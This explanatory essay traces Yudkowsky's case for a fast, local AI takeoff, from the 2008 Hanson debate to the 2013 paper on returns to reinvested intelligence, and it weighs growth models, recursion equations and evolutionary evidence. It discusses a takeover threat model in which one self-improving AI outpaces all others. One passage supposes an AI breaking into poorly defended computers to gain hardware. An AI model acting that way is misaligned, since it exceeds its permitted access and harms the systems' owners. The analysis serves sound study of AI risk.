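# Yudkowsky's argument for a fast AI takeoff, from the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson to "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics"

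## The question of how fast and how widely AI would advance

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used several dozen posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, to debate what a takeoff would look like. Yudkowsky held that a single AI project could improve its own system so quickly that it outran everyone else. Hanson also expected huge changes, but thought much of the world would share in them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, the transcript of a live rematch from 2011, and a technical report in which Yudkowsky restated his case.

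Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had been modelling the economics of machine intelligence since the late 1990s. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit he had helped found in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. His main concern there was what he called Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it improves itself.

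### Good's argument and its gap

Yudkowsky's position goes back to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, which would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo pointed out that writers who quote the line tend to leave out this condition.

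The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any person. It is better at design than people are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same holds for each successor.

This yields a rising sequence, but Good's "explosion" needs more than that. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of intelligence, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, each machine is smarter than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. The steps might also take longer and longer. Chalmers allowed decades for AI to go from human level to smarter than any human, and decades more for it to reach superintelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the technical report in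 the debate volume, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the steps as the open problem. He asks whether an AI that uses its gains in intelligence to become more intelligent will keep getting worthwhile gains in return.

### Two separate questions

A takeoff is fast if it happens too quickly for people and institutions to react. "Hard takeoff" and "foom" are other names for a fast takeoff. A takeoff is local if it happens inside one project, which pulls far ahead of all others, and global if many projects and the wider economy share in it. Yudkowsky used the contrast between local and global early in the 2008 exchange, when he complained in a comment that Hanson should have titled a post "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

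The speed and locality of an AI takeoff can vary independently, but people often conflate them because the most vivid scenario (an AI in a basement takes over the world in a fortnight) is both fast and local. One laboratory with a well-kept secret might draw ahead of its rivals slowly, over ten years. Or a world economy full of intelligent machines might double every month, with thousands of firms copying, licensing and buying one another's improvements. Output would then grow 4,096-fold in a year, too fast for any legislature to keep up, without any single firm necessarily ending up in charge.

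If one AI gets far enough ahead, its goals determine what happens to everyone else, and the people who wrote them will have had only one chance to get them right. In a global takeoff, even a fast one, bargaining, law and competition among many parties still have some influence. Hanson doubted the basement scenario, but he agreed that inequality on that scale would make it very important for the first such AI to be friendly.

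### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson set out his starting point in *Outside View of Singularity*, posted on Overcoming Bias in June 2008, some months before the main debate. The term "outside view" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Taking an inside view of a project means forecasting from its details, such as the plan, the obstacles and the likely course of events, while taking the outside view means ignoring most of those details and asking how similar cases went in the past. Yudkowsky's example is Christmas shopping. People who imagine in detail how they will do it predict that they will finish much earlier than they do, and they would predict better by recalling when they finished last year.

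Hanson compared the arrival of machine intelligence to the few transitions in history he considered similarly large, those in which growth sped up. Between them, he argued, growth ran at a fairly steady exponential rate, which he called a growth mode. The starting dates below come from the June post. The doubling times come from *Economics Of The Singularity*, which Hanson wrote for IEEE Spectrum the same month, except the one for brains, which comes from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*.

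| Growth mode | Began (years ago) | What grew | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million | Largest brain size | 34 million years |
| Humans, as hunters and gatherers | 2 million | Population | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 | Farming population | About 900 years |
| Industry | 200 | World economic output | About 15 years |

Each mode grew roughly 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before, and each switch took less time than a single doubling under the old mode. If the pattern holds once more, the next mode will be far faster still, but estimates of its doubling time vary. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message of June 1998 announcing the work, Hanson (1998) put it between one month and four years. In the May 2000 revision of the growth-modes paper, Hanson's preferred model gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and a simpler one gives about two and a half weeks to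 four years. The June 2008 post gives a week to a month. Yudkowsky's 2013 report, citing the 1998 work, gives a month to a year.

The 2008 range also does not quite follow from the round numbers. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is three weeks. Hanson's preferred model assigns industry a doubling time of 6.3 years once the industrial transition is complete, and dividing that by the same two numbers gives a range near a week to a month.

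This is thin evidence for such a precise forecast. There are only three transitions to learn from, the early data are guesswork, and the quantity that doubles changes from brain size to population to output. Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and projecting growth over the next hundred years. World output actually grew 37-fold, compared with 35-fold in the simpler model and only 22-fold in the preferred model. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* found the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, but saw no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern. The method also has a limit. Yudkowsky granted that outside views beat inside views for software projects that resemble earlier ones, but expected outside views to do worse on something that differs more from its predecessors than they differ from each other.

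### An economy of brain emulations

Growth statistics cannot show what would cause the next jump. Hanson's candidate was the brain emulation, or em, a software copy of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record every part of every neuron, model how each kind of part turns inputs into outputs, and run the complete model on a computer. Hanson thought this was the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century because engineers would not need to understand how the mind works.

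Computers and electricity left the growth rate roughly where it was, but the IEEE Spectrum article argues that ems would raise it because labor earns such a large share of income. Most innovations improve one sector, and each sector is small. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make the capital used in manufacturing cheaper, and that capital is less than a tenth of the American economy. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Once a computer can do a worker's job, firms can make workers as fast as they make computers, without raising and schooling them for twenty years. The cost of a worker then falls as quickly as the cost of computing, which has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. Faster economic growth also provides more money and more users to support the development of better computers. Hanson's earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*,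 modelled machines that at first raise human wages by complementing human work and later lower them by replacing it.

In this forecast, cheap copies of ordinary minds are enough for very rapid growth, even though no machine becomes smarter than a person. Yudkowsky thought that this left out the most important part, since AI minds might also become faster, larger and better designed. Still, the forecast shows that a takeoff can be extremely quick without the kind of intelligence explosion Good described.

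Hanson also expected it to be global. In the June 2008 post he argued that with each new growth mode, the first adopters have gained less over everyone else, and he gave three explanations. An economy now doubles within fewer human generations, so an early leader has less time to outbreed the rest. People have become better at sharing information, so a good idea can spread without its owners displacing everybody who lacks it. Regions also depend on one another more. Britain began the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more on outsiders. Hanson admitted that the first explanation depends on how long a generation lasts, and software can copy itself in minutes. A commenter on the post pointed out another weakness: neighbours could see how a farm or a mill worked, whereas a developer can keep an AI's code on its own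 server.

### Three growth curves

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed partly about the shape of a curve, and three shapes cover most of what they had in mind.

In the first, returns are logarithmic. An AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gets back log(w), because each further gain takes exponentially more work than the last. If it adds the gain to its effort and tries again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round returns 6.908, the second 6.915, and the third the same as the second to three decimal places, so self-improvement stalls almost immediately.

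Exponential growth follows the equation dy/dt = ky, which means that growth at any moment is proportional to the amount already there. (Here k is a rate per year, whereas in 2013 Yudkowsky used the letter, borrowed from nuclear physics, for the amount of new improvement that each unit of improvement produces.) The solution is y = y₀e^(kt), and the doubling time, ln 2 / k, is constant. An economy that doubles every 15 years has a k of about 0.046, or 4.6 per cent a year. Each of Hanson's growth modes is a curve of this type.

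In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the level. The simplest case is dy/dt = ay², with the solution y = 1/(a(T − t)). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and y reaches infinity at time T.

Real quantities can follow a hyperbola for a long while, though none can follow it to infinity. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to 24 historical estimates of world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the implied doubling times: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The fit stayed fairly good until the early 1990s, then failed because people chose to have fewer children,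 not because of food or space, as the biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Hanson had this precedent in mind. The best hyperbola he could fit to the history of world output went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, against less than 2 per cent for a sequence of exponential modes.

### Moore's Law with the researchers on the chips

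Yudkowsky's example of how such a curve might arise starts from Moore's Law, in the loose sense that computing speed doubles every 18 months. Human researchers achieve this doubling with brains that don't get faster. He then supposes that the researchers are themselves programs running on the chips they design.

The first doubling still takes 18 months. After it, the researchers run twice as fast and get through 18 months of thinking in 9 months of calendar time. The next doubling takes 4.5 months, the one after that 2.25. The total is

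18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 × 2 = 36 months,

by which time speed has passed every finite level.

That version makes the researchers wait for a full doubling before they move to new hardware. If they get every small gain at once, the limit comes sooner. Write s for speed relative to the start, and τ for the months of thinking the researchers have done. Moore's Law makes s = 2^(τ/18). The researchers' thinking time passes at the rate dτ/dt = s. Put together, these give

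ds/dt = (ln 2 / 18) s²,

which is the hyperbolic equation again. Its solution, s = 1 / (1 − t ln 2 / 18), goes to infinity at t = 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. The first doubling now takes 13 months and the second six and a half.

The idea predates the 2013 report. Chalmers traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 piece in which Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends to a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later marked that piece obsolete, and in the 2013 report he used the example to illustrate feedback, not as a forecast. Chips run into physical limits, and research has to wait for experiments and factories as well as thought. He concluded only that if engineers working at a constant speed produced Moore's Law, then engineers who speed up along with their chips should beat it, perhaps by a wide margin. Anyone who objects that the growing difficulty of improving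 chips would cancel this speedup has to explain how human engineers sustained exponential progress for decades without it.

The example covers only faster thinking, not better thinking. It addresses how fast AI would advance but not how local that advance would be, since the same equation applies to a single laboratory that keeps its chips for itself and to a worldwide industry that sells them to anyone.

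## The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Early in the main exchange, in November 2008, Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 per cent. He thought they agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that few developments had ever mattered as much, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. Hanson asked why one AI would get so far ahead of everyone else.

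### A history of optimization

Yudkowsky's answer began with the history of life. He defined an optimization process as anything that can hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. If you rearrange the atoms of a car at random, you will almost never get something that rolls, let alone a car you would prefer to the original. Natural selection and human engineers both produce things this improbable, so he treated both as optimization processes.

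In Yudkowsky's account, the universe at first had no search that built on its own results. A star that burned unusually long did not make the next star last longer. The first molecule that copied itself changed this, because some of its faulty copies were better at copying, and the search continued from those. Natural selection still needed millions of years to produce a complex new design. Animal brains learned much faster, but what an animal learned was lost when it died. Humans could pass on skills through language and later writing, so their knowledge accumulated. A programmer can now design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

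Throughout this history, the process doing the designing hardly ever changed. Cats are vastly more complicated than natural selection, but their evolution did not alter how selection works. The evolution of sex altered it by allowing selection to recombine the genes of two parents. Yudkowsky thought that rare changes of this kind had begun new and faster epochs. He counted cells among them and, as weaker examples, writing and science. Scientists still think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers, but an AI that could rewrite its own code could redesign all of itself.

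Hanson checked Yudkowsky's argument against the record of past growth. If Yudkowsky was right, growth should have jumped most with natural selection and human culture, and less with cells, sex, writing and science. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two fitted this pattern. Humans, farming and industry had each raised the growth rate by a similar factor. Writing can hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote was of little use to farmers.

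Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when he was considering major innovations. He also thought that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing, because evolution can improve a design while the population shrinks. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 per cent better but burns 10 per cent more energy may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves overall. He granted that some inventions have huge effects without changing the designer, because they make many other inventions possible. These replies protect the theory, but they also mean that the growth record can hardly count as evidence for or against it.

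Hanson's wider complaint was that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had invented, whereas thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics on real cases. In a post called *Test Near, Apply Far*, he argued that new concepts should be shown to work on familiar problems before anyone used them to forecast the distant future. Yudkowsky replied that grouping farming, industry and self-improving AI together nearly settles the argument in advance. He expected a trend to change when its causes change, as when chip researchers are themselves programs running on the chips they design, however well the trend had held before. He also argued that many different concepts can fit the same complicated history and still give different predictions for a new case, so passing Hanson's test would not settle which of them to use.

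### Five sources of sudden gains

Even if the designer never changes, progress can be uneven. Yudkowsky listed five reasons to expect jumps in the growth of an AI.

A cascade is a series of improvements in which each makes the next more likely. For example, farming tied people to one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. Farm surpluses also fed cities, where some people could spend their whole lives on one subject.

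In a cycle, the output of a step becomes the input for the same step. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of further splits each split causes is called k. With the 57th layer in place, k reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died away.

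Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Hanson accepted the idea but expected many insights of narrow scope and only a few of wide scope.

Recursion happens when a system improves the part of itself that makes the improvements. The best example Yudkowsky knew was EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb to design fleets for a space war game called Traveller, and it could revise those rules, including the ones it used for revising rules. It became champion of the game without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to further ones, and Lenat could not get it to start improving again.

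The last source was "magic", Yudkowsky's word for abilities that nobody today would think to list. Victorians might have predicted flying machines and gigantic engines, but not nanotechnology. Likewise, we should expect a mind smarter than ours that looked for ways to improve itself to find some that we have missed. This is a good reason not to be too sure of any upper limit, but it adds little to the probability of a fast takeoff, because Yudkowsky names no mechanism that anyone could examine.

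### Feeding progress back into itself

Yudkowsky relied most on recursion, which he explained with the example of a bond. If you buy a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spend the payments, your total income after t years is 500t dollars, or $50,000 after a century. If you instead reinvest every payment at the same rate as it comes in, your wealth y follows dy/dt = 0.05y, and you have about $1.48 million after a century.

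The general step replaces y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). In the first equation, something outside the system works at a constant pace, and F gives the total progress after a time t. Human brains have played this part in the growth of knowledge. In the second, the progress made so far sets the speed of further progress. What happens next depends on F:

| Progress without feedback | Equation with feedback | Result |
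|---|---|---|
| √t | dy/dt = √y | Grows roughly as t²/4 |
| t | dy/dt = y | Grows exponentially |
| t² | dy/dt = y² | Reaches infinity in finite time |
| eᵗ | dy/dt = eʸ | Reaches infinity in finite time |

Yudkowsky did not expect past trends to continue, because the future would contain a feedback loop that the past had lacked. He used such equations to explain this reasoning, but he did not think anyone could describe a real AI by solving them.

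Many things that look like such a loop are too weak to count. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and an optimizing compiler also makes the program run faster. If you run one on its own code, you get a faster compiler, but it finds the same improvements as before, so a second round adds nothing. Yudkowsky also considered a compiler that finds more improvements when it has more time. If the first round makes it 20 per cent faster, the second brings the total to 24 per cent and the third to 24.8 per cent, and the total never exceeds 25 per cent.

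Hanson opened the exchange with UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart, a computer pioneer, proposed in 1962 that people use computers to strengthen their own thinking. In 1968 his team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference even if Engelbart could have visited the future and seen modern software, because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool was implausible, a self-improving AI was any more plausible.

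Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools could not improve the most important part of invention. Cutting and pasting helps a writer type, but good ideas come from brain processes that a word processor cannot improve. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's mental effort went into working around the typewriter's limits, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. His team also depended on the rest of the computer industry. If a group makes 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up its overall progress by half a per cent. An AI that did its own research would be improving nearly the whole process.

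The statistician Olle Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing overall but was not sure that Yudkowsky had fully answered this objection. Writing might take up 2 per cent of research and the thinking inside an AI's brain 90 per cent, but the 90 per cent might also shrink until slow work elsewhere became the bottleneck. If nothing else changed, making the 2 per cent instantaneous would make research about 1.02 times as fast, while making the 90 per cent instantaneous would make it ten times as fast. The feedback would then stop unless the AI could also speed up the remaining tenth. Yudkowsky expected that it could, by taking over more and more of the work that others had done for it.

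### Whether moderate growth is unlikely

In *Hard Takeoff* and the post before it, Yudkowsky drew his main conclusion, which was that an AI would either stall or become far more capable within weeks or hours once it could make improvements large enough to lead to further improvements. Until then, people would drive its progress. He argued that growth would be steady and moderate only if further improvements got harder at almost exactly the rate at which the AI got better at finding them, and he compared this narrow range to a keyhole.

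His evidence against a stall came from human evolution. Natural selection has no insight, yet it did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and humans did not need a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power to become far more capable. He therefore saw no sign of sharply diminishing returns up to the human level. He also argued that an AI could gain hardware much faster than our ancestors gained brain tissue. It might rent thousands of computers or break into poorly defended ones, which could turn slow self-improvement into an explosion.

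Hanson found the mathematics too simple. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the economy still usually grows only exponentially because other effects slow it down. Anyone can get runaway growth in a model by including two factors that help each other and leaving out the rest.

Yudkowsky guessed that Intel's engineers, who took 18 months to double the power of their chips, would take perhaps 19 months if they had to use computers from 1998, and 17 if they received computers from 2018. A reader who had worked at Intel replied that faster computers sped up chip design almost in proportion, and that design cycles had stayed about the same length because the chips had become hundreds of times more complex. If he was right, chip design had for years become harder about as fast as the ability to do it improved, which is the kind of match that Yudkowsky thought unlikely.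 An industry can maintain such a match by spending more whenever progress slows, but an AI working on its own code might have nothing to keep the two in balance.

The equation does not produce the keyhole. With F(t) = √t, feedback gives growth that neither stalls nor explodes, as it does with every power of t between 0 and 1. Exponential growth requires a power of exactly 1, but the equation doesn't determine whether each doubling takes a day or a decade. Yudkowsky had a better argument about timescales. A computer might take a microsecond or a millennium over a given step, so it would be a coincidence if an AI's progress matched the pace of human politics. But the AI is tied to human timescales at the start, because people build it, run its early experiments and manufacture its chips.

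The recursion argument shows that a fast takeoff is possible if the returns to self-improvement are high enough for long enough. To show that one is likely, Yudkowsky needed evidence about those returns, and his main evidence was the evolution of a single species. Any species clever enough to study its own origins would find that evolution had produced it, however hard that had been, so this history is a weak guide to how hard the next steps would be.

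### Knowledge or architecture

Lenat drew a different lesson from EURISKO, that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand until the system knew enough to learn by reading. Yudkowsky remarked in passing that Lenat was wasting his life on it. Hanson, who had been an AI researcher, defended Lenat in a post called *I Heart Cyc*. If Hanson was right, a capable mind depends less on a clever architecture than on a body of knowledge too large for a small team to collect, so a better design would not suddenly put one project far ahead.

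Yudkowsky thought that sentences typed into a database were not knowledge. Without the hidden machinery that people use to understand them, they were like a tape recording of someone talking. He would not fear Cyc, a database of this kind, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. He cited chimpanzees as evidence that the machinery matters, since no amount of instruction will turn one into a scientist.

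The comparison with chimpanzees shows that architecture is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. People had brains like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented writing, and an AI with an excellent design might also have a lot to learn. Yudkowsky expected it to learn much faster than humanity had, first from its programmers and then from the internet.

### Why the lead might stay in one place

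Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the winner of a race finishes ahead of the others. A lead tends to be large when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and small when competitors can copy one another, follow the same standards or need one another's products. Humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because a chimpanzee cannot copy a human brain the way a farmer can copy a neighbour. Even in a race to build the first brain emulation, Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

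Yudkowsky thought AI would be more like the split between humans and chimpanzees. People cannot install a better algorithm for thinking, so improvements would spread only among AIs, and AIs with different designs might not be able to use one another's parts. A project would also gain more from each improvement if it did more of its own work. Engelbart needed Intel's chips and the power company's electricity and could improve neither, but an AI with advanced nanotechnology might make its own hardware and gather its own energy.

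Hanson replied, in *Shared AI Wins*, that a new technology often starts out in a wide variety of forms and then settles on a few standards, which makes sharing much easier. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, thought that Hanson underestimated secrecy. Shulman argued that governments have kept important military secrets for years, and that a country with the first emulations could copy its most loyal experts by the million. Hanson answered that he had never said that secrets always leak, only that human projects leak far more to one another than humans leaked to chimpanzees.

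Yudkowsky had already noticed, when he wrote about nanotechnology, that a week's lead might not be enough for one group to take over the world. If a hundred groups are racing to build machines that copy themselves, they may first build machines that can make 50, 90 or 99 per cent of their own parts. When one group reaches 100 per cent, its rivals are probably close behind and still have their old weapons. The same could be true of AIs that do a growing share of their own research. A small lead becomes decisive only if crossing some threshold makes a sudden difference, as it did in Fermi's reactor.

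Hanson also worried about the effect of talking this way. In *Total Tech Wars*, he argued that people who believe a rival wants total victory, and that one side's gain is always the other's loss, will refuse to cooperate and may bring about the fight they fear. Yudkowsky did not accept that one dominant power had to mean conquest. He wrote that a mind more powerful than all others could still leave people alone if it cared about their happiness. Neither point settles whether a takeoff would be local, since a prediction can be true even if spreading it is dangerous.

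### What remained unresolved

By December 2008, Hanson thought he had still not seen a strong central argument. As he understood the claim, an AI would double its ability about 60 times in roughly a week. Few specialists in AI or economic growth expected anything like that, and he saw no reason to treat the origins of life and of the human mind as the right precedents. Yudkowsky responded with a list of his beliefs but left out most of his reasons. In it, he made the claim easier to defend by allowing that a takeoff lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week. Sixty doublings would then come every 12 days instead of every 2.8 hours, which is still hundreds of times as fast as the world economy doubles.

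They debated again in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion concerned locality, or whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate. Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards, though he gave the result little weight.

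Kaj Sotala later condensed the blog posts and the live debate into a 56-page summary, which Häggström thought fair but of little use to anyone who had read the originals. Hanson did more to narrow the dispute in his reflections on the 2011 debate. He now thought the most important question was whether the undiscovered insights into how to build a thinking machine were few and powerful or many and small. If they were few and powerful, one team might find an insight that let its AI discover the next ones faster than the rest of the field combined.

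## The 2013 paper on returns to reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used the term "return on cognitive reinvestment" for what an AI gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. An AI might reinvest by spreading onto more computers, moving to faster ones or rewriting its own algorithms.

### Why the pile took two minutes to double

The paper opens with Fermi's 1942 nuclear pile. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron count rose and then levelled off each time. If each neutron directly produces an average of k more, and k is below 1, a chain started by one neutron dies out after an average of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. When k is above 1, the count keeps growing. At k = 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes,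 long enough for the count to rise about 16,000-fold.

Each doubling took two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrive late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. The rest, called prompt neutrons, gave a k of only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons allowed. If prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the whole rise would have taken 1.4 seconds.

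The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on how long each round of improvement takes as well as on k. An AI that rewrites its code can use the result at once, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. An investment that returns 0.1 per cent an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the returns are reinvested, so Yudkowsky expected an AI to prefer it to one that returns a hundredfold once a year.

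He set out three cases. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1, because each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more work. Engineers might build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that a million copies achieve little more than one. Computer chess seems to fit, since exponentially more computing power raises Elo, the standard chess rating, only linearly. But whether returns diminish can depend on the scale. Elo is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, and the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning.

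In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, replacing brains with silicon changes little, and any single AI matters little compared with seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.

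An "intelligence explosion" needs k far above 1 and quick rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky argues that people have never been able to use their gains to improve their own brains, but an AI could, so its growth should rise well above the human curve.

### The Lucas critique

Hanson's outside view favours combustion because it extends a measured trend. Yudkowsky answered with an argument from economics about the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment that economists had observed while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists can predict the effects of a new policy only by modelling the old pattern's microfoundations, which are the preferences, technology and constraints that produced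 it.

Moore's Law likewise describes the progress in chips made by brains of a fixed design. Yudkowsky wanted separate estimates of how hard chips are to improve and how able the researchers are. In about 21 hours, minds a million times as fast as ours would experience as much time as passed between Socrates' birth and Alan Turing's death. He found it hard to believe that such minds would still need 18 months to develop the next generation of chips.

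Yudkowsky had the same complaint about Hanson's economy of brain emulations, which adds more minds but not better ones. He informally ranked the returns on more minds lowest, those on larger or faster minds higher, and those on better-designed minds highest. In response to a draft, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought these omissions all made the forecast too low.

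The Lucas critique shows that a trend may break when its causes change, but not by how much. Nobody has measured the difficulty curve that Yudkowsky wanted to use instead, and he conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. The outside view is also hard to apply, because people disagree about what to compare AI with. Hanson chose farming and industry, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's Law. One online commenter chose past beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true.

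### Evidence from human evolution

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky did not conclude that a fourfold increase in hardware produces human intelligence. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, our ancestors would have reached human intelligence much sooner.

The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and leave the energy for something else, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, where more efficient lamps lead people to spend more on lighting.

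The timing of human evolution also counts against sharply diminishing returns. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to us. One objection is that competition among early humans probably came to depend more on intelligence, so there may have been more selection for it in the shorter interval. Yudkowsky replied with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with s = 0.03 has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 768 generations, while one with s = 0.003 has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes about 7,700. If each improvement to the brain had raised fitness much less than the last, the brain's evolution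 would have almost stopped.

Yudkowsky admitted a gap in this argument, because fitness is not the same as intelligence. If people preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny gain in ability could bring a large gain in offspring. He concluded that very recent evolution had not strongly selected for larger brains, partly because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He thought it plausible, but not established, that the benefit of extra intelligence to survival and reproduction had levelled off. The record is therefore evidence against sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, but not against their starting near our level.

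The 2013 paper also deals with the objection that any species able to study its origins will find that evolution succeeded. If many burglars each have five hours to pick five locks, each of which usually takes far longer, the few who succeed will on average have spent equally long on each lock, however much the locks differ in difficulty. By the same reasoning, very unlikely steps in evolution should lie far apart in Earth's history, and the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to contain one. This answers the objection well for that period, though an unlikely step may lie further back.

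### Language as a one-time gain

The strongest objection is that much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from people being more numerous and from their talking, writing and building on what others have learned, rather than from individual brains. The Moon landing, for example, was the work of many people. If the big gain came from starting to accumulate knowledge, an AI cannot repeat it, and a better brain might not put the AI as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

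Yudkowsky replied that people may be only just past this threshold. They pass on skills through slow speech and years of schooling, whereas AIs could copy a skill directly and run thousands of copies of their best researcher. He also raised the obvious objection that going from no sharing to a little may matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing. In response, he cited the printing press, which made sharing easier and seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had.

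Yudkowsky was "extremely skeptical" that such a young species had already crossed every important threshold, especially since people cannot rewrite their own minds or add hardware to them. That is reasonable, but he granted that growth records can hardly confirm or refute it. The objection also weakens his argument from brain size. Larger brains may have become worth the energy they use because there was more to learn from other people, in which case they would be weak evidence about the returns to an AI redesigning itself.

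### From evolution to engineering

Evolution gives no direct measure of how hard a mind is to engineer. Yudkowsky argued that engineers should find each stage easier than natural selection did, because they can plan a whole design before any part of it works. Evolution, for example, has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, since a partly formed wheel is useless. But stages that were short for evolution need not be short for engineers, who might, for instance, take 80 years to match *Homo erectus* and another 90 to match us. Yudkowsky would have been astonished by this, because people share most of their brain structure with chimpanzees, and anyone who could build that much should be able to build the rest. His argument assumes that engineers would build something like an animal brain. He acknowledged that chess programs had beaten people with methods that were no use for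 anything else.

Yudkowsky's main prediction was "bottleneck or breakthrough". Natural selection improved brains under roughly steady outside pressure. When a mind improves itself, he argued, its progress depends on its own ability, so a weak mind gets stuck unless people help it, while a strong one improves faster and faster. He expected only a narrow border between the two outcomes, and thought that any mind on it would be moving towards a breakthrough. This prediction has the same weakness as the "keyhole" of 2008, since feedback can also produce growth that neither stalls nor explodes.

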